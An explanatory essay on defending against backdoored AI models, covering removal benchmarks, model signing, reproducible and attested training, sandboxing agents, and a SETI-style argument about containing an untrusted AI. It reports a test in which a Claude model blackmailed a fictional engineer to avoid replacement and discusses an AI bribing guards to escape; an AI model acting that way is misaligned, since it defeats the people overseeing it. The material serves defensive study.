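Cleaning the input is less promising for language models because a trigger can be an ordinary piece of context that the model needs for its work. *SilentCall* (2026) studies this kind of backdoor in agents and notes that cleaning cannot remove the trigger unless the user knows what it is.

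TrojAI measured success by fidelity, which combines the reduction in attacks with the accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (*A*<sub>before</sub> − *A*<sub>after</sub>) / *A*<sub>before</sub> × *C*<sub>after</sub> / *C*<sub>before</sub>

Here *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is the accuracy on clean inputs. For language models, a score on a general knowledge test replaces accuracy. If a treatment cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For a model that had no backdoor, only the accuracy part counts. Someone who downloads a model cannot calculate the attack success part, because measuring it requires the trigger.

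In a June 2024 test on image classifiers, simply deleting weights scored 0.52. A team from SRI, a research institute, scored 0.79 with a network that rejected suspicious images and at least 0.94 with one that corrected the classifier's internal activity. With correction, the trigger still worked 7% of the time, so an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

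SRI trained its networks on 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and the networks also needed 300 clean reference images. In a separate experiment, attack success after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source, and to 26% when five of the 300 images contained triggers.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. They say that removal methods reduce the threat, but "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". They add that most of these methods rely on rules of thumb that an adaptive attacker can easily defeat.

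### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge, held from November 2025 to February 2026 as part of an academic conference on secure machine learning, tested removal under conditions closer to those faced by someone who downloads a model. Entrants received language models with backdoors, but no training data, description of the triggers or clean version for comparison. The challenge's *Competition Rules* required each final entry to run within 24 hours on a single A100, a data-centre processor released in 2020.

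The Anti-BAD Challenge had six tasks: two in generating text, two in classifying it and two in several languages. For each task, entrants had three models with backdoors, all of the same design, according to the challenge's *Starter Kit*. The organisers supplied a simple baseline that averages the models' weights, which can dilute a backdoor that is not common to all three while keeping the abilities they share.

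The score is the geometric mean of usefulness on ordinary inputs and resistance to the backdoor, so 90 could mean 90% on both, or 100% on one and 81% on the other. The clean reference is a model that the organisers trained without a backdoor. The final results of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) for the three leading teams were:

| Task | AIST_ICT (1st) | UNIST (2nd) | ptrcklv (3rd) | Clean reference | Averaging baseline |
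|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.29 | 89.69 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.79 | 93.64 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 87.26 | 83.90 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 87.64 | 91.69 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 95.11 | 94.30 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 68.33 | 67.32 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.07 | 86.76 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

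The winner beat the clean reference overall and on five of the six tasks. This does not mean its models are safer than a clean one, because the reference is a single honestly trained model, not an upper limit on the score, and combining three models can improve ordinary accuracy as well as weaken a backdoor.

On the generation tasks, which most resemble chatbot use, the winner scored slightly below the averaging baseline. The other two teams each beat the baseline on one generation task and fell below it on the other, in each case by less than two points. The leading entries clearly beat the baseline in classification, where the winner scored about 20 points higher.

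Averaging takes little compute, but it needs several compatible models whose backdoors differ. Someone who downloads a single model does not have these, and a supplier who publishes several versions could put the same backdoor in each. Entrants also had help that a downloader lacks. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page says they could practise on examples containing triggers during the development phase, although the final test used new models.

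### The gap between proofs and practice

The proofs hold against any supplier, including one who knows the method, but they apply to functions so simple that the user may not need to download a model. For example, someone with a few hundred reliable house prices could fit a linear function directly. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest looking for broader classes of real data with suitable structure, and for methods that use the model's weights.

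The practical methods work on models people use, but nobody has proved that they remove every backdoor. Researchers measured the methods' success on backdoors they had planted themselves. As with detectors, a hostile supplier can test backdoors against the published methods, but not against the user's exact procedure if it involves private data and random choices. Removal is therefore probably somewhat harder to prepare for than a public scanner, though how much harder is unknown.

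A user could also combine treatments, for instance by correcting the model and then rejecting suspicious inputs, as Reese and colleagues recommend. If one treatment stops 90% of triggered attacks and another independently stops 80% of the rest, 2% get through. But a backdoor built to survive one treatment may also survive the other, so the real figure could be much higher.

### Retraining on trusted data

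The surest way to remove a supplier's backdoor is to discard the weights and train a new model on trusted data, but this loses nearly everything the user downloaded the model for. Methods that need less computation preserve more of the model's value by keeping more of its weights, but the backdoor may remain in those weights.

Reese and colleagues describe a method that fine-tuned a copy of the suspect model on only 5% of the clean training data and used the copy to guide the repair of the original. Training a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of text, for example, would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A processor that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours for the full text and 700 hours for 5% of it. A company could afford either, but it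 is not known whether 5% would be enough for a model of this kind.

Trusted text may be harder to obtain than processor time. Five per cent of 260 billion tokens is 13 billion, far more than people could read. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, so text copied from the public web would not qualify as trusted without further checks. In specialised fields such as medical imaging, even small clean datasets can be expensive. Methods that need no data avoid this expense, but Lin, Liu and colleagues write in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* that they "still lag significantly in performance".

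Whether a user can practically train a replacement from scratch depends on the task. A bank with years of its own loan decisions can train a small classifier and lose little by rejecting the downloaded model. A user who wants a general assistant can't do this, because the model's broad abilities come from training that the user cannot repeat. Light retraining would preserve those abilities, but the user would still depend on weights that the supplier chose.

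## Signatures, build records and verified training

A user who depends on a supplier's weights can still ask for evidence of where the weights came from and how the supplier made them. Makers of ordinary software have worked on this problem for decades. The best-known warning about it comes from Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. Checking the compiler's source code does not rule this out, because a compiler is usually compiled by an earlier version of itself, and a tampered version can pass the tampering on to its successors. Thompson's backdoor let him log in to a Unix machine with a password he had chosen, and it left no trace in the source code.

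Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack could work at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to find. In the lecture's subtitle, he suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement about the program.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a practical check. In the simplest case, the user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the final result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source code.

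The new compiler and the suspect one will usually be different files, because different compilers translate the same code differently. But both came from the same source code, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile that code. A hidden addition to the suspect compiler would make the outputs differ.

The method requires a suspect compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a second compiler that can compile the suspect compiler's source code. The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as nothing in it interferes with this test. The user can choose it after the attack, so an attacker would have to tamper in advance with every compiler the user might pick. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted.

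If a compiler passes the test, people can learn what it does by reading its source code instead of its machine code. Somebody still has to read the source code, because a compiler that passes can still be harmful.

An AI model's training data and training code correspond to source code, the training process to the compiler, and the weights to the finished program. A user who could repeat the training and get identical weights would know that the data and code produced the model. However, training rarely gives the same weights twice, and the data is too large for anyone to read in full. Most tools now in use therefore start with the easier task of checking whether the file has changed since its maker released it.

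### Checksums and signatures

A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A user can therefore check a download by calculating its hash and comparing it with the expected one. A match shows that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

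A digital signature links a file to its signer. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model, stores the weights for a month, and then uploads them to a sharing site. A user who already has the laboratory's public key downloads them. The table shows which kinds of tampering each check would catch.

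| What the attacker changes | Checksum on the download page | Signature made at release | Signature made when training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or training code | No | No | No |
| Stored weights, before release | No | No | Yes |
| The site's copy of the file, and the download page | No | Yes | Yes |
| The file on its way to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An intruder who can replace a file on the site can usually replace the checksum beside it too, so users should get the checksum from somewhere else. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible and again when publishing it, because an insider could otherwise alter the weights in between. It also tells users to check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

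If nobody has stolen the signing key, a valid signature proves who released a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the signer is honest or that the model is safe. The attackers who put malware on Hugging Face in November 2026 controlled the accounts they used, so they could have signed their files with valid signatures.

CoSAI treats a signature as attaching a name to a claim. The claim may be that a file has a certain hash, that the developer made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, or that the model has some property, such as a test score. Users decide whose claims they trust, then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can identify who signed it and stop trusting that signer.

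### Model signing in practice

A downloaded model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An attacker can do harm by changing any of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for covering them all with one signature. The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. The user's software verifies the signature, recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the hash on the list. A chat template altered after signing would fail this check.

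The developer can sign with a permanent key or use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates. These leave attackers with no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account or automated process that requests them can still sign.

Adoption began with companies that run their own model catalogues. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) reported that Google's Kaggle had also integrated the format. These signatures help people who download from well-known suppliers, but they do little for someone considering a stranger's model, because a valid signature only shows that the stranger released the file.

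Large models are slow to sign and verify. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and that every alteration requires new hashes and a new signature. At two gigabytes a second, hashing one terabyte takes more than eight minutes. The paper proposes doing the work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and rechecking only the parts that have changed.

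A signature identifies who made a file, but a signed file can still contain executable code. Safetensors, a weights-only format, keeps executable code out of the weights file regardless of who made it. A user can require both. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that refuses all pickle files, even those with a valid signature.

### When users run a converted copy

Many people run model files that the developer never signed. Volunteers quantise models to fit on ordinary computers, storing each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of 16. This changes the whole file, so the developer's signature no longer matches, whether or not the volunteer was honest. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the volunteer could have added one before signing.

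The user could check a converted copy by repeating the conversion from the developer's signed weights and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the usual format for such copies, and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and other source material were available for 148, but no file or description recorded the computing environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

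Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight converted files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the four-bit files in the main format they studied. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact number of bits used in each part, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor. A different compiler setting would make the output the same on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

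Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when rebuilt. If model conversions could be reproduced at a similar rate, users would no longer have to trust the converters. They would still have to trust the original developer, because an accurate conversion preserves any malicious behaviour in the original model.

When an exact match is impossible, examiners can check whether one model was derived from another. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes patterns in the weights that can show this even after common kinds of further training. These patterns could expose a supplier who lies about a model's origin, but they do not show whether the later changes were harmless.

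### Build records and bills of materials

A signature identifies who released a file, while a build record describes how they made it. The main standard for software build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). An SLSA record names the source code repository, the exact version of the code and the automated process that produced the release (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). The record is signed, so an attacker cannot edit it later without being detected.

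An attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, shows the strengths and weaknesses of signed records. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of the software through the project's own release process, so these versions had valid records. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more versions, which had no records. Nesbitt explains that this difference helped investigators tell the two groups apart. Users who required a valid record would have rejected the later versions but accepted the first ones.

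Build records are more common for software than for models. The JavaScript registry npm has created them by default for one of its publishing methods since July 2025, while support in OpenSSF's model-signing tool was still only planned when CoSAI wrote its guidance. Adoption has been hard even for software. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 online discussions about SLSA problems, which found that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication.

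A bill of materials lists a product's ingredients. For a model, these might include the datasets, the earlier model it was built from and the software libraries. In *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, Hemingway (2026) recommends such lists so that organisations can see what their AI systems are made of. Two existing software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI components.

A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with accurate bills of materials can quickly find which of its models used that dataset. But a dishonest supplier can leave something out, and nothing in the finished weights would reveal the omission. A build record produced by the supplier's own machines has the same weakness, so catching a lie about the training requires checking the training itself.

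### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to run the declared training program on the declared data and compare the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original. An honest repetition also usually gives different weights.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but still round, so the order of addition can change the result. A GPU divides each sum among thousands of small units that work at the same time, and different GPUs divide it differently. Over many training steps, tiny discrepancies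 can grow until the two models give different answers.

Training runs with the same random seed can still produce different models. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found this across three types of NVIDIA GPU, even when the software and the settings for repeatable calculation were also the same. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the problem to how specialised circuits add numbers. The details are often not public, so an auditor with different hardware cannot easily imitate these circuits.

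If a checker accepts weights that are only close to the expected ones, a dishonest supplier could hide changes within the permitted difference. Earlier "proof of learning" schemes had this weakness. The supplier saved copies of the weights during training, and a checker repeated short stretches of it, allowing for small differences. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged such evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a related scheme in which the supplier hands over the data, the code and the saved weights for a series of tests. Truthful suppliers should pass these tests and others should usually fail. The scheme resists several of the known forgeries, but it relies on an assumption, which may not always hold, about how models memorise recent data. A test that is only probably right about the dataset as a whole may also miss the few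 hundred documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Srivastava and colleagues instead made the repetition exact. The supplier calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and another down, so the supplier records the direction and the auditor copies it. With this method, the three GPU types produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

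If the results differ, the two sides can find the disputed step by comparing hashes of their weights, which each side has for every saved point. They start with the hashes from halfway through the run. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating this narrows a million steps to one in about 20 comparisons. A judge with modest equipment can then run that step and see who was wrong.

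### A training run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose pretraining anyone can check one step at a time. It is more than ten times the size of the GPT-2 model in the 2024 experiment. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 400 billion tokens with 48 data-centre GPUs over about 28 days. They published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full copy of the weights from every 100th step.

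Gensyn's software makes every kind of processor calculate the same way. It adds numbers in a fixed order, uses one rule for multiplication followed by addition, and treats extremely small numbers as zero because Apple's GPUs do so. It also keeps the training text in the same order however many machines share the work. An auditor can then replay a training step on an ordinary PC or an Apple computer and should get exactly the published result.

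A fixed formula generates all the random numbers from one published seed, 42, so the supplier cannot choose them one by one. This matters because some of the undetectable backdoors described in 2022 require tampering only with the random numbers.

Replaying the whole run would take one GPU of the same type about 3.7 years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. This is a guarantee only if the volunteers cover every step, because a supplier could cheat in a single step by swapping in different weights. An auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have only about a 1.2% chance of checking that step. Partial checks are much more likely to catch a supplier who cheated in many steps.

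Exactness made training on the full cluster about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as the makers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scored worse, averaging 25.4 on a set of benchmarks to OLMo 2 1B's 31.9.

The speed penalty may shrink. *CertiSum* (November 2026) reports training that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format, though the speeds are not directly comparable because it uses four-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem" and cites progress on reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training. Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining, so an assistant built from Open-1B would need its post-training audited too.

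Thompson's warning still applies to the audit. Gensyn's calculation library is proprietary, so an auditor who uses it to replay a step is relying on a tool from the supplier being audited. Wheeler's answer would be a second, independent library that follows the same rules and gives the same hashes.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A supplier could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show how it trained a model without publishing the data. Such a proof convinces a checker that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing else about the secret inputs. The supplier would publish a hash-like commitment to the dataset, then prove that running a stated training program on that dataset gives the released weights. Unlike proof-carrying code, this would not prove what the program will do.

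Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because the supplier has to turn every multiplication in the training run into a mathematical statement. The first practical proofs covered simple statistical models such as logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) handled a network with 10 million weights and took less than a second to prove each update on 64 examples. Kaizen, a later system, proved the training of an image classifier called VGG-11. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per training step, while Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a batch of 16 inputs.

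At 15 minutes a step, proving Open-1B's 80,957 training steps one after another would take more than two years. It would actually take much longer, because each step processed millions of tokens through a much larger network than the one behind the 15-minute figure.

Liang and colleagues report much shorter proving times for language models, but for a different kind of proof. The supplier commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some text, so the supplier cannot swap models or prepare for that text. The supplier then proves what score the model gets on it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Although the method's name includes the abbreviation for "proof of training", the proof does not cover the training. A model with a backdoor would still pass, with its true score, unless the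 auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a chip. The processor contains a secret key and a protected area designed to prevent interference from outside, even by the machine's owner. It hashes the program and data it receives, runs the program, and signs a statement linking those hashes to the result. If the program trains a model, the statement links the dataset to the finished weights.

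This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip does the ordinary calculations at close to their normal speed. Model size therefore has no obvious limit, although public demonstrations are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that uses attestation to control which machines may run a model. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips, and it covered only where a finished model runs, which is simpler than attesting to weeks of training on thousands of processors.

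The user has to trust the chip's maker, the software built into the chip and the protection of its signing key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, since the attacker can then sign any statement. A hostile supplier is well placed to extract a key because the chips are in its own building, and a government that controls a chip factory might not need to extract one.

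The chip could also be malicious by design, as Thompson suggested. Wheeler explains that his method could in theory apply to hardware, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. He cites University of Michigan researchers who in 2016 built a processor containing sabotage that a single factory employee could have introduced. Attestation is therefore most convincing when the user distrusts the supplier but has good reason to trust the chipmaker.

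### A perfect record of poisoned training

All these methods can work perfectly and still certify a malicious model. If the training data is poisoned, an exact replay will reproduce the backdoor, a cryptographic proof will confirm that the supplier followed the procedure, and an uncompromised chip will sign the result. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge this limit for bias, writing that their audit does not remove it but lets an auditor know what may be present.

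A successful audit of Open-1B's training would not rule out a backdoor, though nobody has suggested that the model has one. About 80% of its training mix came from the public web. Gensyn relied on the filters that the datasets' makers had applied, which mainly remove duplicates and low-quality text.

The record is still useful because people can search text far more easily than weights. Lamerton and Roger found signs of a secret loyalty by having an AI model read a sample of the training conversations, whereas questioning the finished model had revealed almost nothing. Such a search helps only if the supplier trained on the published data. Without verified training, a hostile supplier could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. Exact replay would detect the switch, so the two checks are much more useful together.

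Pretraining data is harder to search than a small fine-tuning set. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 600 years of nonstop reading. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their attack. If Open-1B's dataset contained that many, a random sample of a million documents would miss them all about 47% of the time. An automated search could check every document, but a careful attacker would try to make the poisoned ones look ordinary.

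However, researchers can search a published dataset again whenever their tools improve, as they can with downloaded weights. If someone notices that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave, researchers can also search for that phrase and may find the documents responsible. Developers may have trained other models on those documents too.

A detailed record also helps to assign responsibility. If replaying a step gives a different result from the published one, the supplier's record is wrong. If the record is right but the data includes poisoned documents, investigators can ask who added them and who was supposed to check them. If the original weights are clean but a converted copy differs from an exact conversion, suspicion falls on whoever converted them. Signatures make it difficult for any of these parties to deny releasing what they signed. The threat of exposure may deter a company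 with a reputation to protect, but it does little to deter someone using an anonymous account.

Few suppliers offer such records. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia among the models whose makers publish both data and methods, while the makers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM release weights but disclose the rest only in part. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Zero-knowledge proofs would preserve that secrecy, but the public could not search the data, so an independent inspector would have to search it in private. Verification is also hard to add afterwards because, as *Training Leaves Traces* notes, models already in circulation lack the necessary training records. Users of most open-weight models downloaded today can verify only who released the file and that it has not changed since.

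## Using an unverified model with limited access and checked outputs

A user who can confirm only who released a model may still have good reasons to run it. Treating the model as hostile means assuming that it contains something harmful that every check has missed, and making sure that the harm would be small. The user, unlike the supplier, controls what the model can access and what people and programs do with its output.

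### Restricting what the model can reach

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations that run somebody else's AI systems not to "run models right away in the enterprise environment." Organisations should first examine a model in a separate secure zone. They should run it inside a hardened virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a container, a lighter form of separation. A firewall should allow only connections on an approved list, and the system should log inputs, outputs and errors.

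A model that only answers questions needs no network connection, so a user who distrusts it can block its network access entirely. The table lists the main restrictions.

| Restriction | What it limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine | Access to the user's other files and programs | Damage to whatever is on that machine |
| No network connection | Sending data out or fetching instructions | Harm through answers that people use elsewhere |
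| No passwords or access keys | Acting in the user's name | Misuse of private data in the prompt |
| A short list of approved tools | Actions the user did not plan for | Misuse of an approved tool |
| Logs that the model cannot change | Nothing directly, but investigators can trace and repeat a harmful answer | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |

The NSA's advice treats the secure zone partly as a stage before normal use. This can catch malware that starts as soon as a file loads, but a backdoor can stay inactive throughout the examination and act months later, when its trigger arrives. A user who does not trust the supplier therefore has to keep the restrictions in place for as long as the model runs.

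Agents are harder to restrict because they need some access to be useful. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's payments, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission for every action. A supplier with a backdoor in the agent's model could get the same powers without taking over any tool.

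The agencies recommend access keys that expire when a task ends, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August.

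Human approval becomes impractical if it covers every action. At ten seconds each, approving 2,000 actions a day would take more than five and a half hours, and ten seconds is rarely enough to notice a subtle problem. Automatic monitoring can cover more actions. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from eight countries, recommends monitoring inputs and outputs for anomalies that could indicate a backdoor. This might catch an agent that suddenly asks for the payroll file, but it is much less likely to catch a harmful answer that looks ordinary.

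### How much can leave through the output

A model on a sealed machine can still affect the world through its answers, and running it is pointless if nobody uses them. If the answer format allows *N* different answers, each one carries at most log<sub>2</sub>*N* bits of information.

A classifier that returns one of eight labels can pass on at most three bits per query. A chat model that returns 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can pass on up to 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>50,000, or about 15,600 bits, which is about 5,200 times as much. Most possible replies of that length are gibberish, so a reply that has to read like normal English can carry much less than the maximum, but still far more than three bits.

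The amount of information each answer can carry matters if the model sees secrets and an outsider can read its answers. The classifier would need at least 86 answers to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, while 17 tokens from the chat model could be enough. If the classifier also reports its confidence as a 32-bit number, each answer can carry 35 bits instead of three. Users can reduce this amount by asking for only a label, a rounded number, or a choice from a fixed list.

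Restricting a model's output to a few bits does not limit how much damage an answer can do. A malware filter gives one-bit answers, and a single wrong one can let an attacker into a company. However, a narrow output makes the possible harms easier to list. The owner of an eight-label classifier can work out what would happen if each label were wrong, and add a second check where a mistake would do serious harm. A chat model has too many possible replies for anyone to do this.

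Flawed code is an ordinary example of harm through output. Suppose a shop owner runs a downloaded model on a laptop with no network connection and asks it to write a page where customers can reset their passwords. The page works when the owner tries it, so the owner installs it on the shop's website. But the page does not properly check who is asking for a reset, and anyone who knows this can take over a customer's account. The laptop's isolation worked, but the owner moved the harmful code to a machine with the network connection and customer data that the model never had.

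The flaw would not prove that the supplier was hostile, since honest models make similar mistakes.

### A program from an unknown sender

The extreme case is a program from a sender the recipient knows nothing about. Researchers have discussed this case in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for artificial signals from space. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the US particle physics laboratory Fermilab, suggested in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that such signals could contain harmful information and might need to be decontaminated. SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) compares his proposal to the precautions scientists took with the first Moon rocks in 1969.

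*Keeping Watch for Interstellar Computer Viruses* (David, 2003) reports that Carrigan saw little need for precautions with a short interstellar message, such as one under 100 kilobytes that repeats about every ten seconds. A long message would be more dangerous because the sender would almost certainly have compressed it, and the recipients would have to run the sender's unpacking instructions before they could read the rest. *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) quotes Carrigan's warning that a message could be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent. A model with billions of weights presents the same difficulty.

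Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute was less worried. He told David that radio searches averaged signals over seconds or minutes, which would erase a detailed message before any computer could run it. Marcus Leech, a computer security expert, examined whether aliens could exploit a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which an overlong input overwrites part of a program's memory. According to the SETI League, Leech concluded that they could not, even under the assumptions most favourable to them.

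Leech's argument applies to a virus that has to break into unfamiliar software, but not to a program that people choose to run. McConnell (2021) explains in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* how a message could teach a simple programming language through examples. From "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3", readers could work out that "?" means addition. They could then build software to run the sender's programs without understanding what the programs do. People who download a model are already in this position. They also lack the protection Leech describes, because the supplier knows exactly what computers and software they use.

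Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, argue that no quarantine is certain to work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can study a simple message, such as an image, on paper. A complex one may require a computer, which would have to run the sender's code.
2. Suppose the message contains an AI, and a cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it.
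3. Researchers have to talk to the AI, since there would otherwise be no benefit in running it.
4. The AI can offer them something they badly want, such as a cure for a guard's dying daughter, and ask for a favour in return. Nobody can be sure that every guard will always refuse.
5. If there is a nonzero chance of escape in any single period, the AI will eventually be free.

They conclude that a recipient who is unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy a complex message.

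The argument relies heavily on the guards. There is some evidence that an AI might pressure people. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. But the operators could make sure that nobody who talks to the AI can release it, and require two people to approve any change to the restrictions. If each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, both would give in only once in 10,000 cases. In practice, the chances would probably not be independent, because an offer that persuades one person may also persuade the other.

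The third step is also false for some uses. People could benefit from an AI that returned only mathematical proofs, which a program could check without any guard having to read them.

### Whether escape is only a matter of time

The fifth step does not follow without a further assumption. Let *h*<sub>*t*</sub> be the chance that the AI escapes in period *t* if it has not escaped already. The chance that it is still contained after *n* periods is

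(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If the yearly chance of escape, *h*, is always 0.1%, the total chance is about 10% after a century and 63% after 1,000 years, and it keeps rising towards 100%. But if *h* is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance over all time is just under 2%, even though escape is possible in every year. Eventual escape is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity or one of them is 100%.

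The chance of escape might fall if the operators learned from failed attempts and improved the restrictions, or rise if the guards became careless or the AI learned how to influence them. The operators could limit the total risk by running the AI for a short time and then erasing it. If the chance of escape is at most *h* in each of *n* periods, the total chance is at most *nh*. At one in a million per day, the risk over a week would be at most seven in a million. Nobody knows how to measure *h* for an alien AI, so this does not prove that a short run would be safe.

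Erasing the program also helps only if there are no other copies. Hippke and Learned point out that containment is impossible if amateurs can receive the message too. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so one user's precautions protect only that user.

Despite the title of their paper, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they judge the risk to be very small and the potential benefit very large. They do not put numbers on either. Suppose reading the message brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it does not. On average, reading is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is human extinction and counts as a million times the benefit, the probability must be below about one in a million, so a risk that is very small by everyday standards could still be too large.

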